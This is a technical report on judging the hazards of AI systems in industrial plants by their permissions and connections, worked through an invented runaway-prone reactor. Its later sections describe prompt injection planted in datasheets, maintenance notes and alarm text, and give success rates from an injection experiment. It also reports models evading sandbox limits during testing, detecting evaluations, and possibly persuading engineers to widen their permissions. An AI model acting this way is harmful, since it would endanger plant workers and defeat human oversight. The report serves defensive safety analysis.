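# Assessing the hazards of AI systems in industrial plants by their permissions, access and connections

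## How industrial plants are controlled and how their hazards are reviewed

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water utilities have begun to install artificial intelligence (AI) close to equipment that can catch fire, burst or poison people. A hazard assessment works out what physical harm an AI system could cause, how often, and what would stop it. An AI system here means a model together with its tools, data sources, accounts and network links, as installed at a particular plant. Reviewers look at the system's permissions (the actions its accounts and tools are allowed to perform) and its connections (the communication paths between it and other systems), because the same model can be nearly harmless with one set of these and intolerable with another.

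The methods come from process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases. Engineers in that field had established ways of reviewing control equipment long before machine learning. An AI system is added to a plant that already has controllers, alarms and emergency shutdowns.

### A reactor and its control loop

This report uses one invented plant as its example throughout. It is a batch reactor, a closed steel vessel in which operators make one load of product at a time, using a reaction that gives off heat. A feed valve lets in one of the ingredients gradually, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel to remove the heat. If the temperature rises too far, an alarm sounds in the control room. At a higher temperature, a separate safety trip shuts off the feed. If pressure still builds, a relief device opens and vents the vessel. The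 accident of concern is a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel.

A runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. It then worsens quickly because heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents. If a reactor with cooling water at 20°C warms from 80°C to 110°C, the temperature difference between vessel and water grows from 60 degrees to 90, so the cooling jacket removes one and a half times as much heat. By the rule of thumb that a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 degrees, the reaction produces eight times as much.

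During normal operation, a control loop keeps the reactor well short of that point. A sensor in the vessel sends temperature readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment. The PLC compares each reading with a setpoint, the target value, here 80°C. If the vessel is too hot, the PLC calculates a correction and commands the feed valve to close slightly. Less ingredient enters, the reaction slows, and the next reading starts the cycle again. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this arrangement in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* and gives cycle times for control loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology.

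Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software also collects the readings from the PLCs and displays them on the operator's screen. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre requests data from its field equipment at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. A database of past measurements and events, called a historian, stores the readings, and a copy may go to the business network, where planners compare batches. Refineries and large chemical sites usually have a distributed control system instead of SCADA, but its parts do much the same work.

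Commands come down by a similar route. An operator can type a new setpoint on the screen, and the software passes it to the PLC. Some plants nest their loops, so that a higher loop calculates the setpoint for a lower one without an operator entering it. An engineer at a workstation can rewrite the PLC's program itself.

### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model, the usual map of all this equipment, sorts it into numbered levels by distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries. It includes a table that matches AI uses to the levels, with levels 4 and 5 combined in one row.

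| Level | Equipment | In the example plant | An AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Temperature sensor, feed valve | Readings supply training data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | A small ready-trained model in the controller spots abnormal readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | SCADA software, operator's screen | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
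| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Production planning, purchasing, head office | Language models and AI agents streamline business processes; other models search plant and office data for cyber threats |

CISA describes these as established and potential uses, so an entry in the table is no proof that any plant has adopted it.

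### The safety trip and the relief device

The reactor's safety trip is separate from the control loop. It is a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings a process to a safe state when it passes a limit. In the example, a second temperature sensor feeds a second logic unit, which closes a second valve in the feed line. If the trip relied on the ordinary feed valve, that valve sticking open would both cause the emergency and prevent the trip from stopping the feed. Designers traditionally kept such systems physically and logically separate from the other controls, as NIST notes, though some modern products combine the two and let them exchange data.

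The relief device works without a computer. It is either a spring-loaded valve or a thin disc, and the pressure in the vessel opens the valve or ruptures the disc.

Alarms, trips and relief devices are protection layers, which are safeguards that can stop an accident sequence. A layer counts as independent only if neither the fault that starts the sequence nor any other layer can disable it.

### Hazard and operability studies

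Before a plant starts up, and often again when it changes, a team searches the design for ways it could go wrong. The standard method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It grew out of work at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in 1963, when three people spent three days a week for four months on the design of a phenol plant. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard, calls for a study leader to take a team from several disciplines through the design part by part, using a list of guide words. The usual words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. The team combines each word with a process variable, such as flow or temperature. For every combination that makes sense, it asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.

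On the reactor's feed line, the deviation "more flow" could occur because the valve sticks open, a flow meter reads low, or someone enters the wrong setpoint. Unreacted ingredient would then build up in the vessel and the temperature would rise, perhaps causing a runaway. The team lists the alarm, the trip and the relief device as safeguards, and decides whether they are enough. "Less flow" in the cooling water can cause the same accident, and the European Commission names cooling system failure as the most frequent cause of runaways. Guide words apply to composition too. In one accident in the Commission's bulletin, an operator apparently loaded a resin reactor with a mixture that was 75% reactive ingredient, when the recipe required 50%. The vessel burst and three people died.

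In a HAZOP study, an AI system is one more possible cause of a deviation. If it can write the feed setpoint, the team lists it as a cause of "more flow", along with a sticking valve. If it can only read the historian, the team has to look for indirect routes, such as an operator acting on its bad advice. HAZOP teams commonly assume that ordinary control software may attempt a wrong or badly timed operation of anything it controls, and there is no obvious reason to exempt AI from that assumption.

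A HAZOP yields scenarios without frequencies, and it depends on what the people in the room know. (A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from unsafe control actions instead of deviating variables.)

### Layer of protection analysis

A layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, takes one scenario from the HAZOP and puts rough numbers on it. The analyst needs the yearly frequency of the initiating event and, for each independent layer, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it. The accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and every layer then fails, so the analyst multiplies:

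accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × PFD of layer 3

Suppose the reactor's feed valve sticks open. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a course for engineers, gives the customary values. A control loop, valve included, fails about once in ten years, or 0.1 a year. An operator fails to respond properly to an alarm one time in ten. A trip built to safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades of reliability, gets a PFD of 0.01, and so does a relief valve in clean service. Hence:

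0.1 a year × 0.1 (alarm) × 0.01 (trip) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.000001 a year

That is one burst vessel in a million years. The analyst compares this figure with a tolerable frequency, which in the Kenexis course is 10⁻⁵ a year for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁶ for one that kills several. A bursting reactor could kill several people, so the 10⁻⁶ limit applies, and the design meets it with no margin.

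The example reactor passes only if its layers of protection are independent. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, describes a similar case in which a vessel bursts when overfilled. Its level control loop also drives the high-level alarm. When a failure of that loop starts the accident, Beedle gives the alarm no credit, because the same fault may also disable the alarm. If the example reactor's alarm used the control loop's sensor, the same rule would leave the alarm out of the multiplication, and the result would rise to 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the limit for several deaths. For an independent alarm to get credit, the Kenexis course also requires a constantly staffed alarm station, training, written procedures, and about 20 minutes to act.

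The standard values are rough and can be too high or too low. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses 0.01 for a relief valve as a screening figure in its LOPA handbook, but the values it reports from the literature and industry range from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Beedle suspects that the figure of 0.1 a year for control loops is often too pessimistic, since a site with 200 of them would then have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. Companies' targets for a single hazardous event also vary, typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year. Beedle finds that many choose 10⁻⁶ because they misunderstand the British regulator's figure of that size, which refers to one worker's total risk from every hazard on the site. A LOPA result is therefore accurate to about a factor of ten, which is still enough to reveal a missing layer of protection.

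The AIChE handbook's figure for relief valves applies only if they have an adequate design basis. An explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, on 12 November 2024 shows why this condition matters. According to a 2026 report by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, a vent valve failed closed on a reactor making caramel colouring for the company Givaudan. Heat and gas built up, the sugar in the batch decomposed faster and faster, and the cooling water could not remove enough heat. The emergency relief system opened at the vessel's limit of 75 pounds per square inch, but the pressure rose to 237 before the vessel burst. Two employees died in a control room 40 feet away. The relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. The plant's managers had not known that the sugar could react in this way, so nobody had sized the equipment for it. The relief system's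 probability of failure against that reaction was close to 1, regardless of the value a standard table would have given.

### The AI already in plants

Accounts of industrial plants describe three kinds of AI. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate a quantity or a category, such as a reactor's temperature ten minutes from now. A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into it, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, and may contain either kind of model.

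Predictive models are the typical choice at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA, and several sites run them now. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that in November 2026 the German company Evonik announced it was using models in live operations at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations calculated in advance and recommend operating conditions within seconds. In Evonik's published method, operators review the advice before they adjust anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after operators got a dashboard based on such a model, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the results automatically to the control system, which would remove the operator's review unless the company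 put another check in its place.

At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a pilot system from the automation company Honeywell monitors a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. The extra time is useful because operators may need 20 minutes to respond to an alarm. The Saudi oil company Aramco uses predictive models further from the equipment, to plan production across its refineries, according to Zawya's *Emerson, Aramco deploy AI for improved refining performance*.

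Aramco also has the clearest case of AI agents in direct control. On 29 October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several agents were running the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Yokogawa trained them in a plant simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and then introduced them one subsection at a time. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed intact, and that consumption of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, fell by 10 to 15%. These agents are controllers that learned a task from numerical data, and they have little in common with an agent that reads e-mails and writes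 code. When a proposal mentions an "agent", the reviewer needs to find out which sort it is.

Less public information is available about language models. CISA places them mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and none of the trade reports on Marl, Antwerp, Port Arthur or Fadhili describes one. Vendors plan to go further. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but the announcement does not show that the system is running.

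Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, wrote in July that most industrial deployments of AI agents still monitor conditions and notify a person, who decides. In September, Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, described early adopters moving AI into the control loop and some operators of battery, solar and wind farms exploring agents. The accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible, since Lee describes early adopters and Krans and Idzikowski describe most deployments. All three have a commercial interest in the subject, as Krans and Idzikowski work for an automation firm and Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for operational technology. Krans and Idzikowski also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without company rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems,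 so a plant can be using AI that is missing from its drawings and hazard studies.

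## Why the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another

Suppose the example plant installs a language model to help with its batches. The model could write a weekly summary of old batch records for the production planner, or it could send a new temperature setpoint to the PLC every few minutes. Its training and test scores would be the same in both cases, but only in the second could it overheat the reactor before anyone noticed. Five terms help explain this difference.

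| Term | Meaning | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the AI system can do under ideal conditions | It can calculate a feed rate or write a PLC program |
| Affordance | A resource or opportunity for affecting the world that its surroundings offer | A software tool that sends setpoints; a screen that operators read |
| Permission | An action for which an account or tool has authorisation | The tool's account may set any temperature from 75 to 82°C |
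| Connection | A communication path to another system, with its direction and the traffic it allows | A network route that carries setpoints to the SCADA software |
| Deployment context | The use case together with the environment | Adjusting live batches in a vessel that can run away |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines all of these terms except connection. Connection is needed for plants because the direction of a data link can matter as much as the account that uses it.

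An action usually needs both an affordance and a permission, so people easily confuse the two. Stix and colleagues describe one system that can open a social media site but is only permitted to read posts, and another that is permitted to publish posts but cannot reach the site. On the reactor, the AI system's account might have permission to write setpoints while a firewall blocks its route to the SCADA software. If a technician later opens that route for an unrelated project, the AI system can change the temperature even though nobody has changed its settings. A reviewer therefore has to list permissions that the system cannot currently use.

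Role prompts may steer an agent, but they do not set enforceable limits on what it can do, according to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). If the prompt tells the model never to change the setpoint but its account can still change it, the model still has that permission. Each step also needs its own authorisation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so permission to read the reactor's recipe does not cover sending it to a vendor's server.

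### Granted reach and actual reach

The reach of an AI system is everything it can affect, directly or through other systems. Its granted reach is what the plant intended it to affect, and its actual reach is what it can affect. Karp (2026), writing on a computer security mailing list, similarly separates permission to call a service from the authority to cause whatever that service then does. A program that is allowed only to send requests to a service can still change a database if the service updates the database in response.

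In the example plant, the AI system might have permission only to write a proposed feed rate into a production planning table. A scheduling program installed years earlier copies the table into the SCADA software every hour, and the SCADA software passes the rate to the PLC. The AI system can therefore affect the feed valve, even though it was given access to only one table. To discover this, the reviewer has to follow the output through every program and person that uses it.

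Other people can also exploit an AI system's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by six agencies from five countries, describes an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call the agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches also deletes firewall logs when a user asks it to, which it can do because its write access covers the whole file system, far more than the company intended.

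### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues combine three of the terms into a framework for preventing loss of control, by which they mean large disasters in which people can no longer direct or contain an AI system. They chose factors outside the model because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would make such a disaster possible, which smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. A company can decide what to connect and authorise without settling those questions.

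Under the framework, a company first asks whether a malfunction in the deployment context could have severe effects, and whether complexity or a short time to respond could let it spread. The use also matters. In the report's example, a model that transliterates archived military documents carries much less risk than one in an active targeting system. On the reactor, using a model for the weekly summary likewise carries much less risk than using it to control live batches. Stix and colleagues also ask companies to check for failures that could cascade through connected systems, and they would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

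For each affordance, the company asks whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. A system that writes the weekly summary doesn't need a tool for sending setpoints, so the plant should remove that tool. A system that adjusts live batches does need it, but could also use it to raise the temperature during a cooling failure. The company limits permissions to the minimum for the task (least privilege) and weighs the benefit of any further permission against the loss of human oversight. It repeats this review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

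This framework comes from a review of disaster scenarios, and Stix and colleagues do not measure how much it reduces accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar factors: the criticality of the surrounding systems, access and permissions. Both deal with loss of control across society, but the questions still suit a plant because they are close to the ones a HAZOP team asks.

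### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for assessing deployments is that a model's output can do physical harm only if it reaches equipment or affects a person's decision, and that permissions and connections determine which of those paths exist. If both are true, the same model can pose different risks in different deployments.

For one accident scenario, the reviewer can write:

accident frequency = harmful outputs per year × chance that a path carries one to the process × chance that every protection layer then fails

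The reviewer weighs the result with the consequence, as in a LOPA. The product of the first two terms is the initiating frequency that a LOPA needs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with the same structure for catastrophic misuse of AI: the frequency of initiating events, the probability that the chain of events completes, and the size of the harm. They warn that most such models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. On the reactor, a system that can both raise the setpoint and silence the alarm would violate that assumption.

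Whether an output is harmful depends on the scenario. A setpoint of 95°C might be correct for one recipe and start a runaway reaction with another. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants in the US workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another.

An AI system needs separate error estimates for a wrong word in a summary and a wrong setpoint, rather than one error rate for the whole system. AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, used a generic rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour for software events in its safety study. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticizes this, comparing it to giving every type of car failure the same rate.

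The Therac-25 is also clear evidence that one fault can have very different consequences in two installations. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that an operator who typed the code for X-rays and quickly corrected it to the code for electrons could leave the machine with inconsistent settings. In Texas in March 1986, a man due to receive 180 rads received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later. A second patient died after the same fault occurred in April. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug, but Leveson and Turner call it "just a nuisance" on that machine because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students who edited the Therac-20's settings in odd ways tripped its fuses and breakers as often as three times a week.

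The Therac-20 may well have produced more harmful outputs than the Therac-25, since students kept triggering the bug, but it had a protection layer that the Therac-25 lacked. This comparison involves ordinary software and doesn't measure how much a change in permissions would matter. It does show that counting a program's faults is not enough to determine how dangerous an installation is.

### Testing the premises

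A model can contribute to an accident by producing nothing, which complicates the claim about paths. If the operators at Port Arthur came to rely on forecasts of trouble, a missed forecast could delay their response. The path still runs through a person's decision, so the claim holds if the reviewer counts the absence of an expected warning as a harmful output.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about AI safety cannot be answered without specifying a context. They make exceptions for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are objectionable wherever they appear. Neither exception involves physical harm in a plant. However, their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to many other failures.

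A capable model may find ways to reach systems that nobody gave it access to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Judging a model's hazard by its permissions and connections therefore works only if these include everything it can actually reach, not just what the plant's drawings show. A flaw in a firewall is part of the plant's network before any model exploits it, but a reviewer cannot list flaws that nobody has discovered, and a more capable model is likely to turn more of them into usable paths. The chance that a path carries a harmful output to the process therefore depends on the model as well as the network. Measures that work without knowledge of the flaws, such as leaving out a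 cable or fitting a valve that accepts no remote commands, become more valuable as models improve.

A model might persuade people to give it more permissions. For example, it could give an engineer at the end of a night shift a plausible reason to widen the setpoint range. Stix and colleagues treat such manipulation as a possibility with future, highly advanced systems, but a tired engineer may approve a bad request without being manipulated. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent varied with the apparent risk of the task, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. Control rooms have stricter procedures than most software teams, so these factors may matter less there.

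A hazard assessment should treat everyone who can widen an AI system's permissions as part of the system's actual reach, because the system might persuade them to do so. The plant can then require a formal review of permission changes by people who do not get their information from the system. This makes persuasion harder but cannot rule it out, since the reviewers might still hear the model's reasoning second-hand.

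The choice of model still matters because a better model errs less often. If nothing else changes, halving the harmful outputs halves the accident frequency. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the sensible point that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment. The argument from paths shows that the same model can pose different risks in different deployments, which is compatible with some models being safer than others in the same deployment.

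Better models can also lead plants to remove safeguards. In a hypothetical plant, a new model makes one tenth as many bad setpoint proposals as the old one, so the managers let it write setpoints directly. This removes an operator who used to catch 99 out of 100 bad proposals. Bad proposals fall by a factor of 10, but the chance that each one reaches the process rises by a factor of 100, so accidents become ten times as frequent. The incentive is plausible, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to grant broader permissions as AI systems become more useful.

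Reliability and safety are different properties. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, gives the example of a gun that fires every time, which is safe when pointed away from the shooter in an empty desert and dangerous in a crowded mall. Similarly, an AI system that reliably holds a reactor at its setpoint will still do so when someone loads a mixture for which that setpoint is wrong.

### What a test score tells a plant reviewer

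Developers usually test a model before they know where customers will install it. A score from such a test can show that a capability exists but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, not how likely or how serious its use would be in practice. Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that developers should tailor benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to specific risk scenarios.

Safety engineers have tried assessing parts in isolation before. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes an electric motor that a carmaker might fit at each wheel, on the rear axle only, or in other arrangements. Analysing every possible use proved harder than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

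The software around a model can alter its results too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports worse safety results with one arrangement, map-reduce, which divides a task among several calls to the model and merges the answers. The experiment could not establish how much of the decline came from the unfamiliar setting. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output changed depending on how users accessed it and whether it could search, and that accuracy scores missed significant differences. A plant that adds its own tools, documents and prompts is therefore using a system that the developer never tested.

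A model that makes no harmful choice in 1,000 test decisions could still have a true rate of 3 harmful choices in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that makes 100 setpoint decisions a day, or 36,500 a year, would produce about 110 harmful outputs a year. The protection layers would have to deal with any that reached the process.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble conditions at the plant. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concludes that testing provides little information about the risk when a model behaves differently under conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. Suppose the model mishandles a faulty temperature sensor, and such faults appear in one test case in 10,000. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including one. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. The *International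 AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that mentions it might be in a test, and notes that situational awareness lets models produce different outputs in evaluation and in use.

A reviewer can still use model-level scores. A model that confuses units or misreads trends in a simple test is a poor candidate for advising operators, whatever its permissions. If two models have taken the same relevant test, their scores help the plant choose between them. A high score on a hacking test is a reason to search harder for unintended network routes. A low general score is less reassuring because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes when discussing much larger disasters, specialised abilities can create serious risks when a system influences important decisions. A small predictive model with no language ability could still burst the reactor if it controlled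 the feed.

To estimate harmful outputs per year, the plant needs tests of the complete AI system, with its own tools and data and with the faults that its HAZOP identified. It also needs to know when the vendor changes the model, because an update could make earlier test results obsolete even if every permission and connection stayed the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons traditional safety arguments fail for AI.

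## What the system can read

Even an AI system that only summarises old batch records for the production planner needs permission to read them. Read access creates three hazards. The system may disclose plant data to someone who could use them to cause harm (disclosure). It may produce wrong output because the data are wrong or out of date (error). People who can write to its sources may be able to steer its output (influence).

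### Disclosure

CISA separates engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, control logic and safety documents, from short-lived measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. A single old temperature reading is of little use to an attacker, but a reactor's logic diagram shows the temperature at which the trip closes the feed, and its HAZOP report lists the ways the vessel could burst and the safeguards against each. A plant can change a stolen password in minutes, but stolen drawings can stay accurate for years because, as Dark Reading points out, industrial equipment rarely changes.

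A plant's measurements become more sensitive as they accumulate, because a year of them can reveal a recipe or a pattern of shutdowns. CISA warns that a model trained on these measurements may retain them in statistical form for longer than the plant otherwise would.

Attackers already look for engineering data. In 2025 several state-aligned groups located engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm files, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which summarises a Dragos report. Dragos says one group, Kamacite, mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout the year.

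An AI system can make this work easier by gathering scattered files in one place. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant from the equipment maker GE Vernova that helps engineers at two gas power plants find out why a turbine shut down. At one plant, its database joins the logic of seven controllers, including the safety controller, in a network of 221,406 items and 402,240 links. An engineer can use it to trace in seconds a chain of causes that might take hours to trace by hand, and someone who stole a copy could do the same. The database and the model run on a single server inside the plant because site policies forbid sending the data out.

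A plant can also limit how much data the AI system exports. *PVDetector* (2026) gives sample instructions that forbid a read-only production-line monitor from exporting sensitive data or logs of more than 1,000 records. A plant that wants such a limit should set it in the database or on the network as well as in the prompt.

### Errors in the data

Suppose the AI system reads a copy of the historian that lags by ten minutes, while the reactor warms by 1 degree a minute. The system reads 80°C when the vessel is at 90°C. By the earlier rule of thumb, the reaction is producing twice as much heat as at 80°C, while the cooling jacket removes only about a sixth more. A sensor that has drifted 10 degrees low causes the same error, and a faster data link would not correct it. If a sensor fails and the historian repeats its last value, the missing data look like an unusually steady batch.

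Some data are missing because the events are rare. CISA says safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial datasets. A well-run plant has few records of near-runaways, so a predictive model has little training data on the conditions in which a forecast would be most useful.

Documents also go out of date. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on running computer networks, points out that stale instructions can be worse than none when they guide operational changes. On the reactor, an old procedure might give a feed rate that was safe only with the previous cooling pump.

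A system can also misread a document that is correct. Fu and Gabriel's team had an image-reading model reconstruct a turbine controller's logic from a 6,979-page printout. Single pages looked plausible, but only 51% of the connections the model extracted were real. The model missed links that crossed page boundaries and sometimes dropped the word "not" from a logical condition, which reverses that part of the condition. The team then learned from control engineers that the design software could export the same logic as structured data, which took under ten seconds to load. They now rebuild the database from a new export whenever the plant changes its control configuration.

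### Influence through readings and text

Anyone who can write to a data source can create such errors on purpose. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated an electricity network with 26 solar installations whose owners asked to raise their output. A program approved requests when it predicted that voltages would stay safe. When an attacker falsified the readings from the solar units, the program approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Taking new voltage readings from the same units only reduced this to 94%, because the attacker controlled those too. When the records mistakenly listed a solar unit on the wrong phase of the line, the program approved 42% of the unsafe requests. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so the rates would be lower in ordinary operation.

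A language model may also follow instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases by letting people type commands into web forms, but developers can prevent it by passing the typed text to the database strictly as data. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a complete fix. Filters, special training and labels around outside text make an attack less likely to succeed, but some risk remains.

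A plant's AI system might read text written by many people. A supplier could put instructions for the model in a datasheet, where a human reader might overlook them, and a contractor could do the same in a maintenance note. Alarm messages often include device names, so anyone who can rename a device can insert text for the model to read. The inserted instructions might be to leave out a hazard or to report a part as inspected.

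Recent models are better at resisting this. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examined text planted in computer logs that security assistants read, much as they might read alarm messages, and found that production-class models now mostly resist direct forms of injection. In November 2026, Xia also had three Claude models from Anthropic decide on the solar requests. When only the readings were false, none of the models' decisions caused a voltage violation, and the models checked independent meters in at least 89% of runs without being told to. Xia then added a note that verification was not required. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three, approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet 5.5 approved 1 after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none.

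What an AI system reads can do more harm when the system can also act. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated a nuclear control room run by AI agents. Attackers who could only send messages made the plant lose a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model.

### The spec-sheet experiment

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested prompt injection on six kinds of industrial paperwork.

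| Task | What the model read | What it produced | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | Industrial datasheet | Standard digital product record | 70.4% |
| Quality control | Inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | Inspection report | 70.4% |
| Hazard classification | Supplier's safety data sheet | Summary of chemical hazards | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | Sensor logs and technician's notes | Work order | 64.0% |
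| Procurement | Supplier's quotation | Compliance record | 62.8% |
| Customs | Shipping manifest | Tariff codes and restricted-substance flags | 59.0% |

The attacks had five aims: to override the original instructions, leave information out, falsify it, break the required format, or leak something confidential. In the indirect condition, the researchers hid the injected text at a random place in the source document. In the direct condition, they added it to the end of the prompt. They ran 3,000 trials with an attack and 150 without, on synthetic documents they had checked by hand.

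Overall, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded, with success rates of 57.0% for indirect attacks and 73.2% for direct ones. The indirect rate is relevant to a doctored datasheet. The direct rate applies when an attacker can alter the request itself, for example in an automated system that builds prompts from incoming messages.

The average depends heavily on which models the researchers picked. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% against Mistral-7B, all small models with downloadable weights. They succeeded 55.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. The average for the two commercial models is 33%, about half the average for all five. Most of the five are well behind current models.

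Falsification was the most successful attack in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. It worked in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude, where none of the other four attacks exceeded 5%. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles an ordinary request to fix a mistake. This is worrying for a plant, because someone reading a tidy work order has no reason to suspect that a number in it is wrong. Success rates for attacks that removed information varied most by task, from 27% in predictive maintenance to 78% in quality control.

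A program scored the attacks by searching the output for text that suggested success, and nobody checked whether the models did the normal task correctly. This method might count an attack as successful when the answer quotes a false value only to reject it, so some success rates may be too high. In one procurement trial, Claude kept the true price of $11,040 and reported a suspected injection that tried to change it to $0.01. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number as out of place but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning.

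The experiment did not test any defence against a comparison group. The researchers think a ban on extra fields in the output made it harder to break the format, but attacks on the format still succeeded 61 to 71% of the time, about the same as the overall average. The choice of model made the largest difference. Watson and colleagues also recommend checking facts against several sources and having people review the output. Both are sensible, but the experiment did not measure how much they would help.

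Each of these percentages is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. To use them in a LOPA, the analyst also needs the frequency of attempts. If one doctored safety data sheet reached the example plant every ten years, a model with GPT-4o's overall rate would produce a corrupted summary about 0.056 times a year, and one with Claude's rate about 0.011 times. The frequency of attempts is a guess, and attackers who notice a success may try again.

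### Whether read-only access is safe

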